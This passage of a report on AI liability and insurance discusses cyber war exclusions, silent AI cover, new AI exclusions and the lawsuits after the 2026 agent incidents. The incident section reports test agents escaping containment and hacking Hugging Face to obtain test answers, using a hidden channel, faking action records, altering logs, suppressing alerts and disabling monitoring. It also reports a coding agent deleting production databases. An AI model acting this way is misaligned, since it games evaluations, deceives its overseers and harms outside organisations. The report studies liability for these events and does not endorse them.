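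Snape (2026), in *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*, describes attacks in 2026 on water systems in at least seven American states, including more than 30 systems in Minnesota. Federal investigators suspected Iranian hackers but had not definitively attributed the attacks. Water is an essential service under the model clauses, but the utilities kept running by switching to manual controls. The damage was therefore probably too small to trigger the exclusion for major harm to a state. If the attacks were part of the 2026 conflict with Iran, an insurer could instead try to use the exclusion for wartime operations.

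Rosanes (2026), in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, similarly expects insurers to cover most state-linked intrusions into companies, but says slow attribution holds up claims. Some insurers see an opportunity in the gap and have started to sell cover for state-backed attacks again, as Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* reported in August 2026.

### Whether the uncertainty affected precaution

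The lawsuits are good evidence that ambiguous insurance policies can delay payment, move losses between companies and lead insurers to rewrite contracts. They provide little evidence about how ambiguity affects spending on computer security, because the courts had no reason to ask whether Merck, Mondelez or anyone else would have spent more under clearer policies.

The ambiguity may have had little effect before the attack. The trial judge accepted that Merck had not expected the exclusion to apply to cyberattacks. Merck's insurers did not expressly raise it until March 2018, eight months after the company reported its loss, and Zurich had offered Mondelez money before invoking the exclusion. If neither side noticed the problem, it could not have made customers more careful or led insurers to demand better security. In the economic models discussed earlier, a firm knows its liability is uncertain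 and plans accordingly. AI developers are more likely to fit that description, because lawyers and legislators have publicly debated their liability for years.

After the disputes, customers knew that an insurer might refuse to pay for a state-backed attack. That gave them a reason to keep better backups and separate their networks, but they could also negotiate better policy wording or buy other cover. Insurers that exclude such attacks save less by requiring precautions against them, although many of those precautions also stop ordinary criminals, whose attacks the insurers still cover.

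The cases are also a poor guide to how developers behave because Merck and Mondelez were victims seeking reimbursement. The company most similar to an AI developer was the maker of M.E.Doc, the accounting software whose updates spread the malware, and it was not a defendant in either lawsuit. An insurer that pays a claim can often take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but an accounting-software company probably couldn't pay $1.4 billion. Clearer insurance for Merck would therefore have given M.E.Doc's maker almost no additional reason to secure its updates.

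## How insurers are treating losses caused by AI

Many businesses use AI but hold insurance policies that don't mention it, just as older policies didn't mention hacking. Since about 2024 insurers have been rewriting these policies, some to exclude losses caused by AI and others to cover them explicitly. If the new policies make safe agents cheaper to insure than dangerous ones, businesses will have a reason to buy safer agents, and developers may have a reason to build them.

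### Silent AI cover

Suppose the restaurant group in the flour case has cyber, general liability and professional liability policies, none of which mentions AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same AI loss can look like a cyber incident, a software error or a professional mistake. The cyber insurer could argue that nobody hacked the restaurant group, and the general liability insurer could argue that the bakery suffered no physical damage. Until someone makes a claim, neither the group nor its insurers know which policy would pay, if any.

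Silent cover also leaves the risk unpriced. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent handles 10,000 orders a year and that one order in a million leads to $400,000 of liability. The expected cost is $4,000 a year. An insurer that never asks about agents will charge the group the same premium as a similar business without one, so customers without agents pay part of that cost.

An approval step that cost $2,000 a year and prevented three-quarters of these accidents would save $3,000 in expected claims. Under silent cover the insurer would keep that saving, so the group would have little financial reason to pay for the step beyond avoiding the deductible and the disruption an accident would cause.

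Insurers also learn little from silent claims. Trout and colleagues note that AI losses are scattered across many types of policy, so no team at an insurer sees enough of them to work out what goes wrong.

### A warning from companies with cover to sell

Trout and colleagues published their report in July 2026. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The 37 authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, though according to a note, not all of them endorse every claim.

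The report estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. This estimate must be rough, because the report also argues that many insurers don't know how exposed they are. As evidence of overconfidence, it cites a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But the two surveys asked different questions about different companies, and a business that runs no autonomous agents doesn't need such a system.

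AIUC's analysis of public data suggests that the rate of AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025, although Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy to support strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the worst incidents became more serious, from a chatbot's bad refund advice to lawsuits over deaths. Rare, very large losses are harder to insure than frequent small ones because the insurer must hold more money in reserve.

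The report recommends that regulators and Lloyd's set a date for ending silent AI cover, as Lloyd's did for cyber. It also recommends that insurers pool incident data and base premiums on tests of each agent, and that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents. According to the report, these changes could allow large companies to buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030.

Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC who co-wrote the report, replied that legal liabilities had held back the use of AI at larger companies. That explains why customers might want cover but doesn't show that the risk is as large as the report suggests. AIUC sells both insurance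 and certificates, so it would gain if silent cover ended and if insurers rewarded certification. But large insurers with no AI policies to promote have also filed exclusions, which suggests that they too worry about AI losses they haven't priced.

### What insurers claim to cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 products that advertise AI cover, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations, using product pages, regulatory filings and press reports available by May 2026. They found no public position, or the product was irrelevant to the threat, in 969 cases. The insurer claimed to cover the threat in 243 cases, the position was silent or unclear in 127, and an exclusion applied in 91.

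They divide the threats into four tiers:

- those that several products claim to cover, such as false statements by a chatbot and copyright infringement
- those that mostly fall under silent policies, such as employees using AI tools without permission
- those that insurers exclude from particular policies, such as errors in AI-generated building designs
- those that conventional private insurance handles badly

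The last tier contains three different problems. The first is an agent that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages to outsiders. Criminals can hijack such an agent so easily that its owner should redesign it before looking for insurance. The second is a company that lies about its AI, since insurers don't cover deliberate deception. The third is a flaw in a model that thousands of insured businesses use, and it is the only one of the three that Leung and colleagues consider new.

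The study measures the coverage that insurers advertise rather than what their contracts oblige them to pay. If a product page mentioned "AI agent failure", the researchers counted every threat that the phrase plausibly included. For example, an agent breaking into a wholesaler's website would count as covered, even if the contract excluded unauthorised access to other people's computers. The researchers describe their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

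The choice of products also affects the result, because more than half of the 26 items advertise AI cover. The study probably undercounts exclusions, because the researchers counted the standard American exclusion against only three threats but expect it to apply to many more in practice.

The coverage insurers advertise does not closely match publicly reported incidents. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, Leung and colleagues found none involving model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Yet insurers advertise seven products as covering drift, and only three as covering deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. But drift happens slowly and may cost a business money without making the news.

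### The new exclusions

Most American general liability policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to add three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if it arises out of generative AI |
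|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". Agents built on language models almost certainly fit this definition. Other systems are harder to classify. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that lets thousands of defective products through a factory's inspection. An insurer could argue that each "pass" is a response, while the manufacturer could reply that a system that only sorts parts is not generative.

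The phrase "arising out of" may extend the exclusions much further. Rosanes (2026) explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that if a contractor used AI for only one cost estimate, the insurer could still refuse a later claim on that project, because the wording requires a connection to AI but sets no minimum amount of use. American courts often read this phrase broadly, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly, as in Merck's case against its insurers. A judge might therefore ask whether the AI estimate contributed to the loss. Lyons expects such questions to lead to new disputes.

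The ISO forms would change little in the flour case, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and physical damage, and the bakery lost only sales. But if the agent had switched off a cold store and ruined the bakery's butter, CG 40 47 would remove cover the restaurant group would probably have had otherwise.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A customer could therefore lose cover because of somebody else's AI. The exclusion also applies to policies for professional mistakes and for claims against directors, where purely financial losses are more likely.

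Other insurers limit what they pay for AI losses instead of excluding them. Assured's *FT Coverage on AI and Cyber Insurance* (2026) reports that QBE and Beazley have capped what some cyber policies pay for certain AI losses, including regulatory fines for misuse of AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are confirming AI cover in their main business policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

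Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that by April 2026 Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents. The article's title overstates its evidence. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state filing records up to 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. Each record shows only that an insurer has filed a form in a state. The forms are optional, so the insurer might add the exclusion to every policy it sells there or to none.

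In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) interviews Erin Kenneally, who says that most companies haven't bought AI policies and that many don't realise they have lost cover. Her company plans to sell evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has an interest in drawing attention to the gap.

### Policies that name AI

Businesses have a growing choice of policies that explicitly cover AI losses. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover, tied to an audit, and its competitor Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Munich Re has backed AI sellers' performance guarantees since 2018. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). However, Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need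 10 to 100 times as much cover as they can now buy.

Insurers differ greatly in how closely they examine agents. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires agents to reach set scores in quarterly tests. Harbor, a startup, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Testudo said before its launch that its policy would involve no invasive audits.

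A business with a careless set-up will prefer an insurer that doesn't audit it. If too many such businesses sign up, that insurer's claims will rise and it will have to charge more, which would eventually make audited cover cheaper for careful businesses. This takes several years of claims, and AIUC and Armilla had been selling AI liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues studied them.

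Trout and colleagues propose that insurers estimate accident rates from tests, to reward safety sooner. The insurer would multiply the cost of an accident by its probability per task and by the number of tasks, then adjust for the agent's safeguards, the industry and the risk of many claims at once. For the restaurant group, $400,000 times one in a million times 10,000 orders gives $4,000, before adjustments and profit. With the approval step, the same calculation gives $1,000.

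Lower premiums for safer AI agents are still mostly a proposal. Leung and colleagues note that some AI insurers refer to published lists of security threats when they assess customers. But Trout and colleagues cite discounts from other industries, such as differences of up to 40 per cent in nuclear plants' premiums based on engineers' safety reports, and give no example of an AI customer that paid less because its agent did well in a test.

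Rare failures are also hard to measure. A test of 10,000 ordinary orders has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a million. An agent that failed ten times as often would still pass nine times out of ten. Testers can do better by creating situations in which the agent is more likely to misbehave, such as an ordering site with an obvious security flaw, but they then have to guess how often the agent will meet such a site in real use.

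Trout and colleagues argue that insurers will judge safety more carefully than ordinary auditors because insurers lose money when they misjudge it. But AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers usually pay the claims. A managing general agent loses money on bad judgements only if its pay depends on claims or if the insurers behind it withdraw.

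### When one flaw causes thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will pay over $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If instead every business uses the same model and one flaw would trigger all the claims together, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

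The real market is somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that this concentration makes large simultaneous losses more likely (Regulation Tomorrow, *Silent AI risks finally make some noise*, 2026). But each developer offers several models with different weaknesses. Many application builders can also switch to another company's model if one stops working, though switching can't undo harm that agents have already done.

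Insurers currently protect themselves with low coverage limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model until they can estimate the risk better. That is prudent for an insurer, but it leaves out of coverage the losses that developers are best placed to prevent.

### From a deployer's premium to a developer's decisions

An exclusion returns the $4,000 of expected liability to the restaurant group. The $2,000 approval step now saves the group $3,000, so the group has a reason to pay for it. The group may also look for a safer agent or delay using any agent. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026)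 treats such delay as a drawback. But delay also means fewer accidents in the meantime, and lost sales give developers a reason to fix the failures their customers fear.

But the group might not know about the exclusion, or might carry on uninsured. If injured parties recover their losses only one time in three, the approval step saves the group just $1,000 and is no longer worth buying. A small deployer may go bankrupt after a serious accident and leave the victim unpaid.

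Affirmative cover can create the same $3,000 incentive through a lower premium, and it provides money for victims. But the discount also shrinks if most victims cannot prove their case.

Suppose the developer could halve the accident rate by spending $150,000 on safety. Across 1,000 deployers like the restaurant group, this would prevent $2 million of expected liability a year. If insurers took $2,000 off the premium of every deployer that used the safer model, deployers would pay more for it, and the developer could easily recover its costs.

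Insurers would first have to distinguish between models, but their present methods focus on what the deployer does. AIUC-1, for example, sets no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. An insurer that excludes model failures has even less reason to compare models, because safer models would hardly reduce the claims it pays.

The exclusion also brings back the uncertainty that explicit cover was meant to remove. The flour accident happened only because the model broke into the ordering site and the software firm had let it change orders without approval. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers often cannot tell a model's failure from a configuration mistake unless the customer keeps detailed logs. The restaurant group could therefore buy a policy that names AI agents and still not know whether it covers this accident.

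Weak bargaining power is another obstacle. The restaurant group is a tiny customer of a developer with few large rivals, so it can hardly demand better alignment training. Insurers acting for thousands of deployers would have more influence, particularly if they charged more to cover agents built on a model with a poor record. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data directly from developers. This would improve pricing, but an insurer that depends on a developer for data may hesitate to penalise that developer's model.

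After paying a customer's claim, an insurer can sue the developer only if the customer's contract with the developer preserves that right. Insuring developers directly would avoid this indirect process. Testudo planned not to insure developers at first, on the grounds that technology companies already had other policies.

Trout and colleagues suggest that the leading AI developers insure against catastrophes by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. American nuclear operators have one, and they inspect one another's plants. Like the proposal to make leading AI firms cover one another's damages, a mutual would give developers a reason to check their rivals' safety work. But AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators do, and might refuse to show one another their models or unpublished test results.

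## Agent incidents and lawsuits of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A nonprofit and the state of California have since sued OpenAI. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December, but OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models before anyone sued over the breach. This is only one company's response, but it is probably the best evidence so far of how a leading developer behaves while its liability for agents is unsettled.

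### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the upper limit of its models' hacking ability, so it ran the test without the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous attacks, as it explained when it announced the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents had been communicating through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

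Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that its agents had first crossed the boundary to the internet on 26 May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and both times the evaluations continued. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

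It is less clear how well OpenAI understood those signs. Its July announcement said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. Both statements could be true if the team noticed strange behaviour without realising that it had led to an attack. How much the team understood could affect whether a court finds OpenAI reckless or merely careless.

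Hugging Face had to stop the attack and investigate it. OpenAI helped investigate and gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI but also asked it for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI agreed.

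Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either lawsuit, but it has a stronger claim than the bakery in the flour case. California's anti-hacking statute lets the owner of a hacked system sue for damages, including the cost of checking what the intruder altered, so the rule against recovering pure economic loss would not block the claim. But the statute applies only to someone who acts knowingly. The security expert Marcus Hutchins made the same point about hacking law generally in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, noting that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

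### The attorneys general's letter

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others, but did not name a statute. They asked the company to stop tests of this kind until it could show it could control them. They also asked it to protect whistleblowers and preserve 11 categories of records, and warned that courts could penalise it for destroying evidence.

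The request for records addresses proof uncertainty. There is little doubt about whose agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI holds almost all the evidence about what it knew and which precautions it skipped. Some of that evidence may also be unreliable. Casar notes that outside investigators found agents faking records of their own actions and trying to alter logs. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not study the agents' use of the hidden channel in May.

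On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general went further than the letter by announcing a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that are unfair or that break another law. LASST argues that OpenAI broke the anti-hacking statute. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST wants only an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

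LASST first has to show that the breach cost it money or property. It argues that it had to divert staff and funds to respond to the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but OpenAI could reply that an AI safety group responding to an AI accident was doing its normal work.

The harder question is whether LASST can prove knowledge. It alleges that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. LASST also relies on AB 316, a California statute that bars defendants from blaming the AI. But the statute only removes a defence, so LASST probably still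 has to prove knowledge.

A liability rule that depends on what the developer's staff knew could weaken the incentive to monitor agents. A developer that watches every test will see most escapes as they happen, but if it reacts slowly, a plaintiff can use the alerts to prove knowledge. It could plead ignorance more easily if it watched only, say, a tenth of the tests. The wilful blindness doctrine limits this tactic only if the developer already suspected what it would have found. A negligence rule does not have this flaw, because a court can hold that a reasonable developer would have been watching.

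LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hopes an injunction will push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. A detailed order could do that by specifying what OpenAI must do before running a dangerous test. This would reduce standard uncertainty for OpenAI and give other developers a model to follow. But LASST has asked the court to forbid "knowingly" accessing computers without permission. If the court adopted that wording and another agent escaped, the parties would have to argue again about what OpenAI knew.

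### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, also under the Unfair Competition Law. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested, without adequate protection, models it knew were dangerous. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

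The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it unreasonably interferes with public safety. That standard is at least as vague as reasonable care. Bonta's office said the purpose of the suit is to keep the public from having to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

California wants an injunction, civil penalties and the return of money that people and organisations lost. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those profits would be hard to calculate because one of the two models in the test was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Hugging Face might not recover much. Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts normally order defendants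 to return only what they took from the victim, and OpenAI did not take the money that Hugging Face spent on its investigation.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The argument could help OpenAI in court, since industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it could also hurt by suggesting that the problem was foreseeable.

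OpenAI trained the models, ran them and chose the safeguards, so neither lawsuit raises much uncertainty about how to allocate liability. But neither plaintiff is suing for negligence, so even a final judgment might not settle how much care a developer must take when testing a dangerous model. Lawyers in later negligence cases would still quote what the judge wrote about foreseeability and safeguards.

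### What $2,500 per violation could mean

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, the most the law allows, from each defendant the court finds responsible. The court could set a lower figure. The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. The table assumes a single defendant and compares the maximum penalty with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion. Revenue in 2026 is probably much higher, which would shorten the times in the last column.

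| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | 8 minutes |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | about 1 hour |
| Each action in that attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | 29 hours |
| Each Californian whom OpenAI misled (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion | 70 days |

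The first three counts would hardly affect OpenAI's finances. Experts quoted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) estimated that the computing power for investigating the breach alone cost $4 million to $15 million, more than the penalty in either of the first two rows.

The last count has some basis in precedent, because California courts have often counted violations by the number of victims or deceptive statements. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had set the penalty at $1,250 per communication.

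If California wins, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the court counts actions and a 10 per cent chance that it counts a million misled users, the expected penalty is about $288 million. The less likely count contributes $250 million of that. A developer that plans around the expected penalty should take the count of users seriously, even though it will probably pay far less.

However, the largest count is for deception, not hacking. A developer could avoid most of that $250 million by making more modest claims about its safeguards, without improving them. The penalties would then give developers a reason to be honest, which is useful, but little reason to improve containment.

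The nuisance claim could be more expensive than the penalties for hacking. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to end a 19-year California nuisance case over lead paint, after an appeals court had required proof that they promoted the paint knowing it was hazardous. An injunction that delayed the release of a major model could cost OpenAI more than either the nuisance claim or the hacking penalties.

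### Incidents that involved other parties

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, using one of Anthropic's models, and a separate company hosted the data. PocketOS and its customers bore the immediate loss, though the host reportedly recovered the data. PocketOS could try to blame Cursor's maker, Anthropic or the host, and each could answer that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Nobody appears to have announced compensation.

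Contracts probably settle much of who is liable here, although this looks like a case of allocation uncertainty. Software companies usually cap what they owe a customer, often at about what the customer has paid them. When a product fails and costs the business that bought it money, American courts also tend to let the business recover only what its contract allows. The liability of Cursor's maker and Anthropic may therefore be fairly clear and very low. Their main incentive to prevent another deletion would then be the reaction of customers who read about this one.

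In the Australian fitness case, the person who lost a place in the class had no contract with whoever made the agent. The user, the agent's maker and the model's developer might all be liable, and the booking company may have had weak security. Axios mentions no payment. If the place was worth $25, hiring a lawyer to recover it would not be worthwhile, even if the law were clear. Developers would have a financial reason to prevent thousands of such small losses only if a regulator or a class action combined them.

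It is also unclear who should pay in Meta's case. In early August the company disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The injured organisation could blame Meta for the model's behaviour or the tester for failing to contain it. A small tester might also be unable to pay damages.

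Making testing companies pay for damage could discourage outside testing, which is itself a precaution. A testing company earns only a fee for running a model that might do millions of dollars of damage. Like the suppliers of implant materials, it might stop taking the most dangerous work or demand that the developer cover its losses. Having the developer cover the losses would be better for safety, since the developer would then pay for its own model's escape and have a reason to choose careful testers.

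In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. The government had to deal with the breach, which would also have affected anyone whose data the agent reached. OpenAI is the obvious defendant, as in the Hugging Face case, but there seems to be no public record of a payment.

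The three-month delay is a clear example of proof uncertainty, because a victim that doesn't know about a breach cannot sue. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days, but few organisations have comparable security staff. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some of those organisations might never have found out on their own.

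### What developers changed

OpenAI made its first changes before the attorneys general wrote to it. Immediately after the incident, it paused runs of its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. By 28 July, it had also shut down the research prototype and restricted access to it.

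On 18 August, OpenAI announced larger changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It had isolated its tests more tightly and now required monitoring of all such training and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. Its earlier monitoring had not always covered these. If staff could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an urgent alert, they were expected to pause the activity.

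The new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If OpenAI monitored a hypothetical $100 million worth of activity a year, the monitoring would cost $20 million, more than ten times the maximum penalty for 700 agents.

OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its investigation on 26 August. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Lotz writes that by late September there were reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents.

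The changes did not solve the problem. Boone reports that in early October, seven weeks after announcing the new monitoring, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Why they changed it

California's rules on hacking, nuisance and unfair competition were the same in June as in August, so a change in the law cannot explain OpenAI's behaviour. The threat of lawsuits was not new either, since Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harm to consumers and several families had sued it over ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI let the evaluations continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so whatever liability it expected then was not enough to make it stop them.

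The breach may have made liability seem more likely, though, because a second escape would be much harder to defend in court. The attorneys general had also threatened action two weeks before the August announcement, and a company with competent lawyers reduces its risk before there is a verdict.

Some of what OpenAI did is hard to explain as an attempt to minimise liability. Monitoring more runs gives it more knowledge, which plaintiffs can use against it. OpenAI also admitted to missed warnings in its report. In its complaint, LASST quotes OpenAI's account of the test, and Bonta cites the company's later disclosures about monitoring. Most of the breach lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed would probably have advised against putting so much in writing.

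Concern for reputation explains the disclosures better. Within days of the announcement, AI executives publicly demanded details, and OpenAI promised a technical report (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)). Silence would have looked worse as other people published their own accounts. Publicity alone would not require a company to pause its largest training run, though Hutchins thought the first announcement was mainly public relations, and announcing that one's models can hack a well-defended company does advertise their ability.

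OpenAI also had a direct interest in containing its agents. Stanciuc reports that in one incident agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. A developer whose agents can take over its own computers has a reason to contain them even if it never expects to compensate anyone else. This incentive is strongest for precautions that protect both the developer and outsiders, such as isolating tests, and weaker for precautions against failures that harm only outsiders, such as the cancellation of the bakery's orders.

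OpenAI said it added the new safeguards because its models were becoming more dangerous. It told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach specifically, and pointed to Astra, an upcoming model that it thought might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Forlini notes that OpenAI had committed in that policy to pausing development at that level. The explanation is convenient for a company facing lawsuits, but it is consistent with OpenAI applying the strictest rules to Astra and other hacking-related work.

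Regulators may have influenced the scale of the changes. Members of Congress were asking questions by 10 August, and some were promoting a bill for an "AI kill switch". The White House's safety commitments and its deadline for external audits came later, but OpenAI may have hoped that visible action in August would soften whatever followed. There is less evidence of pressure from customers. OpenAI kept working on its commercial products during the pause, and the breach did not involve a customer's agent.

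OpenAI probably changed its containment mostly because it was concerned about its own systems and about Astra, and its early openness was probably mostly due to concern for its reputation. Liability may have contributed to both, but one company's behaviour over a few weeks cannot show how much. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic and Meta would help, since they had similar incidents but are not defendants in California's lawsuit. The comparison would be imperfect, however, because both could reasonably fear being sued next.

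Liability had a clearer effect on what OpenAI told the authorities. Casar complained that the company would not release its logs or count its earlier escapes. California alleges that OpenAI answered a subpoena with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's account is accurate, OpenAI, which was fairly open when it could choose what to publish, was much more guarded when its answers might support a lawsuit. Other developers have probably noticed that OpenAI's disclosures became evidence against it.

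## Surveys, contracts and lobbying

Companies' statements about liability depend partly on their audience. A survey answer commits a company to nothing, so it is weak evidence of what the company believes. Contracts, insurance decisions and lobbying are more informative because the company has money at stake, although none of them shows how much a developer spends on safety.

### Surveys of businesses that use AI

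In early 2020 the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,640 European companies for the European Commission about obstacles to using AI. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43 per cent cited liability for damage, making it the most cited external obstacle. Internal obstacles were more common, with 57 per cent of all companies reporting difficulty hiring people with the right skills. The Commission later used the 43 per cent figure to argue for its AI Liability Directive. The survey predates AI agents, so it is mainly of historical interest.

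*Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, by Jia, Eling and Wang, reports a survey of 600 firms in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body whose members would sell any new cover, sponsored the work. More than 90 per cent of respondents said they would value insurance for risks from generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it.

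Jia and colleagues asked respondents how much extra they would pay, as a share of their organisation's current insurance spending. If the restaurant group in the flour case spends $200,000 a year on insurance, an extra 10 per cent is $20,000, five times the agent's expected liability of $4,000 in the earlier example. Some firms may want protection against many other AI risks, but Jia and colleagues themselves call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution.

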